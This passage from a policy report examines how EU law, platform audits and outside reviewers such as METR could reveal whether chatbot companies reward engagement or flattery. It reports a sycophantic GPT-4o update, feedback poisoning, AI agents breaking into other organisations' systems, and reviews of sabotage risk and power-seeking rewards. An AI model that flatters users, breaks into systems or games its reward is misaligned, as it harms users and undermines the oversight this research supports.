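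Anthropic, which took part in that study, gave more general reasons for publishing it. The company considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to plant their data before defenders inspect the dataset and the trained model. It also argued that attackers gain little from learning that 250 documents are enough, since their main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data.

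This argument is weaker for thumbs ratings, because anyone with an account can submit them. Users still can't write the answers they rate, but the coding result suggests that this isn't always a large obstacle. The defender's advantage also depends on having time to look for suspicious patterns. A company that collects ratings for months before training on them has that time, whereas Cursor, with its five-hour training cycle, has to find the patterns almost immediately.

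## European law: a public summary and a fuller file for the regulator

Rivals and attackers can't use training details that only a regulator has seen. The EU's AI Act applies this principle to general-purpose models, such as those behind the popular chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to publish a short summary, give somewhat more detail to companies that build on their models, and keep a fuller file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

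All three duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*, along with a duty to have a copyright policy. Developers of open models must still publish the summary, but they don't have to keep the file or write the documentation for other companies unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to delay many rules for high-risk systems, ban some further uses and give the AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They seem not to have changed Article 53, since the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 shows no amendments to it. One change does affect chatbots. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of a product whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

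### The public summary

Companies must write the summary using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers data from every stage of training, including the later stages, when user ratings influence the model.

In the section on user data, a company ticks yes or no to say whether it trained on people's interactions with its AI model, "e.g. user input and prompts", and ticks again for interactions with its other services. If it used such data, it describes in general terms which services the data came from and whether the data were text, images or something else.

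The section doesn't mention ratings. A thumbs-up probably belongs here because it is part of a user's interaction with a model, but a company might also report it in two other sections. One covers other sources, gives "human generated data through reinforcement learning" as an example, and requires a narrative description. The other covers synthetic data, including AI feedback used in reinforcement learning. A reward model's scores are arguably AI feedback, even if it learned from people's ratings.

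How much the public learns depends on which section the company uses. If a dataset fits several categories, the company generally picks the most relevant one and reports the dataset only there. A company that counts ratings as user data can therefore tick "yes", name its chatbot and never mention ratings. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI confirms training on interactions but doesn't mention ratings. This seems to meet the requirement whether or not ratings were used as a reward.

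Companies don't have to report the number of ratings in the template either, whereas California's law requires at least a range for the number of data points. For text, the template only requires a company to say whether all its training data together came to less than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more. The European Commission left out such details on purpose, to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

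The summary would also have been little help in the sycophancy case, even if the rules had already applied in April 2025. OpenAI would presumably have ticked "yes" for user data before the faulty update, and a new reward computed from the same users' clicks would not have changed that answer. The summaries before and after the update could have been identical. OpenAI does not yet have to publish a summary for GPT-4o, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until August 2, 2027 for models they released in the EU before August 2025.

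### What companies building on the model receive

A company that builds a product such as a customer-service bot on another company's model gets the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The list includes the type and origin of the training and testing data and how the developer prepared them, but nothing about what the developer rewarded the model for.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to give customers, on request, further information they need to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days. The code is voluntary, but most large Western developers have signed it. A tendency to flatter is a limitation, so a customer could reasonably ask about it. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, and could answer with the results of a sycophancy test instead of reward weights.

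### The regulator's file

The file must contain at least the items listed in *Annex XI*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in an unofficial copy. One item is close to a reward composition. It requires the developer to explain its training methods and main design choices, including the goals it trained the model to pursue and, "as applicable", why the various "parameters" matter.

The annex doesn't define "parameters", so its meaning is unclear. To an engineer, a model's parameters are its billions of internal numbers, and nobody could usefully explain the relevance of each. The word could also mean the factors that guided training, in which case a developer might have to explain how much each reward signal counted. The phrase "as applicable" gives developers more room to interpret the term narrowly.

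The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the Code of Practice, suggests that the regulator's file may not need much detail. It recommends 400 words for the whole description of the training process. In its sample answer, the developer trains the model on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data, to align it with human values and make it more useful. The regulator couldn't tell from this answer whether the preferences came from paid raters or from users. As with the sample answer in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company could answer this way without revealing whether it rewards popularity.

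Other items on the form could fill some of the gap. Developers describe how they obtained, annotated and filtered their data, and how they detect unsuitable sources. Annex XI also covers data used for testing, so a company that uses ratings only to choose between candidate models before launch should arguably mention them in the file, though not in the public summary. For the most advanced models, the annex also requires a detailed description of alignment and fine-tuning.

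The table shows where each part of a reward composition would probably appear.

| Information | Public summary | Companies building on the model | AI Office's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a user-feedback signal exists | Perhaps only as a "yes" for user data | Perhaps only as a tick for user data | Probably |
| The list of signals | No | No | The main aims, but perhaps not every signal |
| The weights | No | No | Only if "parameters" includes them |
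| The abuse filters | No | Perhaps a general description of filtering | A general description, probably without thresholds |
| The number of ratings | No | No | Only within the total for all the data |

Signatories of the European Commission's code agree to give the AI Office any information it needs for its work beyond what the form covers, so it could ask for the weights. They also agree to update the documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could compare the versions from before and after an update like the one in April 2025, but would find a new reward signal only if the company had chosen to record it.

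The file may miss some uses of feedback. A company describing how it trained its chatbot could leave out a reward model that, like Chai's, only picks among finished replies.

### Keeping the file confidential

Developers prepare the file in advance but send it to the AI Office only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what the AI Office strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office to get anything from the file, and this limits the number of copies.

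Officials who receive the information must follow *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which protects trade secrets and source code. They must secure the data against intrusion and delete it when it is no longer needed. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Article 78's protection has an exception for cases in which EU trade-secret law permits disclosure. Margoni and King (2026), two legal scholars, point out that these cases include disclosures in the public interest. They see the Act as a layered scheme in which sensitive information goes to small audiences in confidence and information needed for public accountability goes to everyone.

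If documents aren't enough, the European Commission can examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets it demand source code, model weights (the model's internal numbers) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The weights given to reward signals are more likely to be in the training code, which the regulation doesn't mention separately, although employee-level access could well include it. The Commission can also tell the developer to stop logging what its examiners do.

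It may appoint outside experts for this work. It first considers whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in the past 12 months or more. The experts must promise confidentiality and have proper security.

A company accused of breaking the rules and facing a fine has the right to inspect the evidence, which could include another developer's documents. This is the closest a rival could come to seeing a competitor's secrets, but the company itself gets copies with the business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions, and they may not pass anything on. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

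These rules reduce the danger of a leak, but people who have seen a confidential figure may still remember it. The remaining risk depends on what the regulator holds. A completed form would contain a few hundred words about training, and a rival would learn little from it. Training code with exact weights and filter thresholds would be much more useful to a rival or an attacker, so the AI Office should inspect such material on the developer's premises when it can.

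### Who signed the code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Signing makes it easier to prove compliance, but the duties in Article 53 also apply to companies that did not sign.

Meta refused to sign the code and complained that Europe is "heading down the wrong" path on AI, Kroet (2025) reports for Euronews. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Annex XI requires developers to disclose, in confidence, the same details about data that xAI called trade secrets in California. The rules for the European public summary are stricter about sources than California's have been so far, because large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped,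 measured by the amount of content.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it can restrict access to a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the office could even recall a model in extreme cases.

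Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24. Mätzler found the "Simple request for information" more complicated than its title suggests. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

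TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) adds that the requests about copyright and transparency especially targeted companies that had published no training summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. The regulator is therefore still trying to get some developers to publish any summary.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes her as listing security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

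None of these accounts mentions user feedback or reward signals. No one has publicly reported a leak from the AI Office's requests, but four months without such a report is weak evidence that secrets are safe with the office.

### Objections from developers and from outsiders

Developers can reasonably complain that the duties are vague. Two honest companies could read "parameters" differently and hand over very different files, and neither could be sure of avoiding a fine. Developers may also dispute what the regulator "strictly" needs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 decision in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosures of trade secrets in a competition case to be suitable, necessary and appropriate. The ruling doesn't bind the AI Office, but a developer asked for its reward weights could cite the same test and offer only a measure of how often its feedback signal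 favours flattery.

Outsiders can check very little in the public summary. The template requires only a "general description" of the services that supply user data, so the vagueness that the AI Accountability Lab criticised in Anthropic's summary may be lawful. Authors and publishers can check little more, because the summary doesn't identify individual works and the European Commission only recommends that developers answer questions about domains missing from their lists. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

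The public therefore depends on the AI Office to ask good questions, and the Office may not know when to ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") (高, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups made a similar appeal for full enforcement in November.

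The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which could be especially useful for learning about the rewards used in training. Employees like those who spoke to reporters about the sycophantic update could now go to a regulator with the power to demand the documents.

The Commission could also ask for more without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend the contents of the regulator's file as the technology develops, and it can revise the public template whenever it thinks this necessary. For instance, it could add reward weights to the file and another yes-or-no question to the template about whether users' ratings served as a reward signal. An attacker would learn no more from a "yes" than from what OpenAI revealed about GPT-4o in May 2025.

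## Auditors who see what the public does not

The AI Office sees a developer's file only on request. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, independent auditors examine the largest services every year, whether or not a regulator suspects a problem. Some AI companies have also voluntarily let outside reviewers read internal material. Both practices give some idea of what disclosing a chatbot's rewards only to auditors could achieve.

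### What platforms owe the public, auditors and researchers

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Platforms must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they don't have to publish the weights.

Article 37 adds yearly audits for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company hires the auditor, gives it access to data and premises, and publishes the report. The company may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive the full report.

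Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections or mental health. A company that believes a request would expose trade secrets has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it, and must propose another way to provide the data rather than simply refuse. If researchers asked about reward weights, for example, the company might offer to run their calculations on its own computers and hand over only the results.

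Companies can still make access difficult. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that both companies may have used burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That dispute included access to public data, which is much less sensitive than a reward weight.

### FTI's audit of X

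The consulting firm FTI audited X between March and August 2024. Its team of ten included a data scientist specialising in machine learning. The audit covered X's explanation of its recommender systems, the option of a feed without profiling, and researchers' access to data, along with many duties unrelated to ranking.

X told its auditor, FTI, that people could use its tool for reporting illegal content only within the EU, but FTI tried the tool and found that it worked worldwide, according to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI also found that X's rules seemed to apply differently to verified accounts and those with large followings. But it couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

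The published report leaves out the auditors' names. FTI also declined to attach proof of its qualifications, because anyone could then have circulated it. It offered instead to share the proof confidentially with people who asked in writing. Readers therefore had to take the auditors' competence partly on trust.

FTI's harshest findings concerned the risk assessment that every very large platform must carry out. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems. X also said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it did not produce that assessment. Of the 19 services in the first round of audits, only X received a negative verdict on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

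X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same issues and might reach different conclusions. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. In the 86-page report covering the next ten months (X, 2025), BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation.

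Auditors of other platforms have been cautious too. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or assess risks to society, especially those from recommender systems. Companies also help set the standards they are audited against. In Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025), management takes responsibility for interpreting the legal requirements and developing benchmarks for them. Auditors can still ask for improvements, and Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to a recommendation on explaining its recommender systems. But if a company can choose its own definition of "engagement", it has a good chance of passing an audit that checks whether it rewards engagement.

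### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so nobody has yet audited ChatGPT under the DSA.

It is also unclear how much of the chatbot an audit would cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

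Article 27 may not help much. It applies to online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines. It also concerns how a service selects what to show people, whereas a training reward shapes how the model writes. The risk assessment looks more promising, because OpenAI will have to consider how its algorithmic systems affect users' mental well-being. A reward that encouraged flattery would be an obvious thing to include, and if OpenAI left it out, an auditor could ask why.

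### What AI companies have shown METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed internal material at two leading developers by agreement. One review examined a report by Anthropic on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025). METR acknowledged afterwards that on many points it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

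METR read the full risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release part of one. Anthropic had described another passage as intellectual property, but METR found it only commercially sensitive. Readers of a document redacted under California's SB 53 have no outside reviewer to assess the cuts for them.

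METR also asked what behaviour Anthropic's training tasks encouraged. Anthropic privately shared more results from its automated scans for tasks that might reward the pursuit of power, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor. This is close to an audit of rewards, but METR was judging the results of Anthropic's own scans.

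Anthropic and METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could cut sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a power that METR wants to end. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never been published.

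After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope.

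The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI provided about a thousand more after the reviewers pointed out gaps. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. At the top, METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the text indicated otherwise.

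METR couldn't fully verify that its evidence was complete. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign that they weren't. They also picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had the transcripts behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, and they couldn't rule out having been misled.

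### Auditing the claim "we do not reward engagement"

A chatbot company could mislead its users by telling them "We do not reward engagement," even if the statement were true in a narrow sense. The company might train a reward model to predict whether users keep writing, as Chai did, but call the result a quality score. Or it might leave engagement out of training and then release whichever model brings people back most often.

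An auditor would first define engagement broadly, for instance as any measure of how much, how long or how often people use the chatbot. The definition should cover every stage at which such a measure could influence the answers users get. The auditor would then trace the training runs that produced the released model.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training configuration | Lists every reward signal and weight in each run | A signal that the company's description left out |
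| Code and data behind each signal | Checks what the signal measures, whatever its name | A "quality" score based on whether users keep writing |
| Training logs | Recalculates the total rewards from the separate scores | A signal or weight missing from the configuration |
| A saved version of the model | Reruns a short part of the training | Settings that could not have produced the next version |
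| Launch records | Checks which test results decided the release | Engagement as a reason for choosing a candidate |

The logs matter because a configuration file can be incomplete. Suppose the file gives the total reward as the primary score plus 0.2 times the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The auditor checks this formula against the logged totals for three answers (all numbers are invented).

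| Answer | Primary score | Predicted thumbs-up | Total from the formula | Total in the logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The stated formula is missing a term, so the auditor looks through the company's other predictions for each answer and finds one for whether the user will send another message. Its values are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, and each answer's real reward exceeds the formula's result by exactly 0.3 times that value. The company has been rewarding engagement with a weight of 0.3. The stated formula favours A over B, but the real reward favours B. An actual audit would need thousands of answers to rule out a coincidence.

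Someone could also have edited the logs, so the auditor needs to rerun a sample of the training. Starting from a saved version of the model, the auditor repeats perhaps a hundred steps with the stated settings and compares the result with the company's next saved version. The two won't match exactly, because training involves chance, so the auditor repeats the run several times to learn how much the results normally vary. If the company's version falls far outside that range, the company probably used different settings or data.

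The auditor could find no problem in any of these checks even though the reward favours engagement by accident, for example because users give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that draw them into a longer chat. To test for this, the auditor could collect 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which only one answer ends by inviting the user to continue. A neutral reward should score the inviting answer higher in half the pairs, give or take 3 percentage points. A result of 60% would mean training encourages such invitations, whatever the company intended. The auditor could publish that figure alone, like OpenAI's figure for the goblin reward.

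### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an auditor can offer depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The table applies them to the engagement claim and includes the paper's rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
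| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months of testing the model, plus the company's statements | The company denies rewarding engagement, and tests of the model found no obvious sign of it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, with samples of training logs, internal documents and staff interviews | The sampled records contain no engagement reward | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years, with full access to models and training data, and continuous monitoring | No major training run used one | Several million dollars a year |
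| 4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | No run used one, even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Most of the evidence in the engagement audit belongs to level 2, but rerunning part of the training goes beyond that level.

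Level 2 has a serious gap because problems can lie outside the sample. Suppose a company carried out 200 training runs in a year and rewarded engagement in four of them. An auditor who inspected 20 runs at random would miss all four about 65% of the time, and one who inspected 100 would still miss them about 6% of the time. Tracing the history of one released model is more efficient, but the company could leave a run out of that history. An auditor could detect this by comparing the listed runs with records of how much computing power the company used.

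Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and certificates to lapse when something important changes. By that standard, any certificate issued for GPT-4o in March 2025 should have lapsed in April, when OpenAI added a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For a company like Cursor, which can retrain its model every five hours, the auditor would have to monitor the reward settings automatically or certify the process for changing them.

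### Who chooses and pays the auditor

FTI declared that its fee did not depend on the result of its audit and that its team had not worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months. Such rules prevent a company from paying for a particular verdict, but X could still decline to hire FTI again. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and Albert notes that other EU audit rules require it from time to time to keep auditors independent. X's change looks bad because it followed a critical report and X chose an auditor whose industry group had already advised silence.

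Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may go easy on a company because they want more work or continued access. In other industries, regulators and professional bodies often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With so few leading AI developers, a specialist firm could easily exceed that. Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. A regulator could, for instance, collect the fees and assign the auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, so they have an interest in the market for audits. However, this proposal would restrict how their employers could be paid.

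METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it used free access to OpenAI's models that would have cost about $400,000. But it still needs companies to invite it back. METR admitted that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. A legal right of access would relieve reviewers of this worry, as long as the company couldn't choose a more accommodating reviewer instead.

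### The risk of leaks

An auditor who holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. To protect these secrets, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, uses codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and lets only the people evaluating a model see its answers. Its policy also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination.

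In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, an attacker stole a key to publicly available AI models from an app that a researcher had put online, and used about $600,000 worth of credits. In May, hackers probed METR's systems while a software bug was exposing a database of unpublished data. METR had meant the database to contain only data from public models, but some output from sensitive models had ended up in it. METR believes the hackers never discovered the bug, which an independent security researcher reported.

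METR puts details of training processes in its most sensitive category, above the model output that the bug exposed. Reward weights and filter thresholds would belong there. As far as METR knows, nobody gained access to anything in that category, but a rival or an attacker might have benefited if METR had kept a developer's reward weights in the wrong database. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored company laptops, and that separate teams each see only part of the evidence.

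### A verdict the public cannot check

In December 2025, the coalition of state attorneys general that wrote to chatbot companies about sycophancy also called for independent audits. An audit can reassure the public only if people have a reason to believe an auditor whose evidence they can't see. Audit firms sometimes betray that trust. Albert notes that, in a case unrelated to X, a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years.

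Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for financial auditors in the United States. It could read the full reports and withdraw an audit firm's accreditation for careless work. This would help, but the public would have to trust the new body as well.

Readers can at least judge the terms of an audit if the auditor publishes them, as METR did for OpenAI. For the engagement claim, readers need to know how the auditor defined engagement, which models and dates the audit covered, what the company refused to show, and whether the company could cut or veto the report. Without these details, they would learn little from an auditor's statement that the company "complies with its policy on engagement."

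Outsiders can also compare the verdict with the chatbot's behaviour. They could give each new version the same few hundred prompts and count how many answers end with a teaser or an invitation to keep talking. If that number rose sharply, the auditor would have a specific question to answer. The rise wouldn't prove that the company rewards engagement, since other training changes could cause it.
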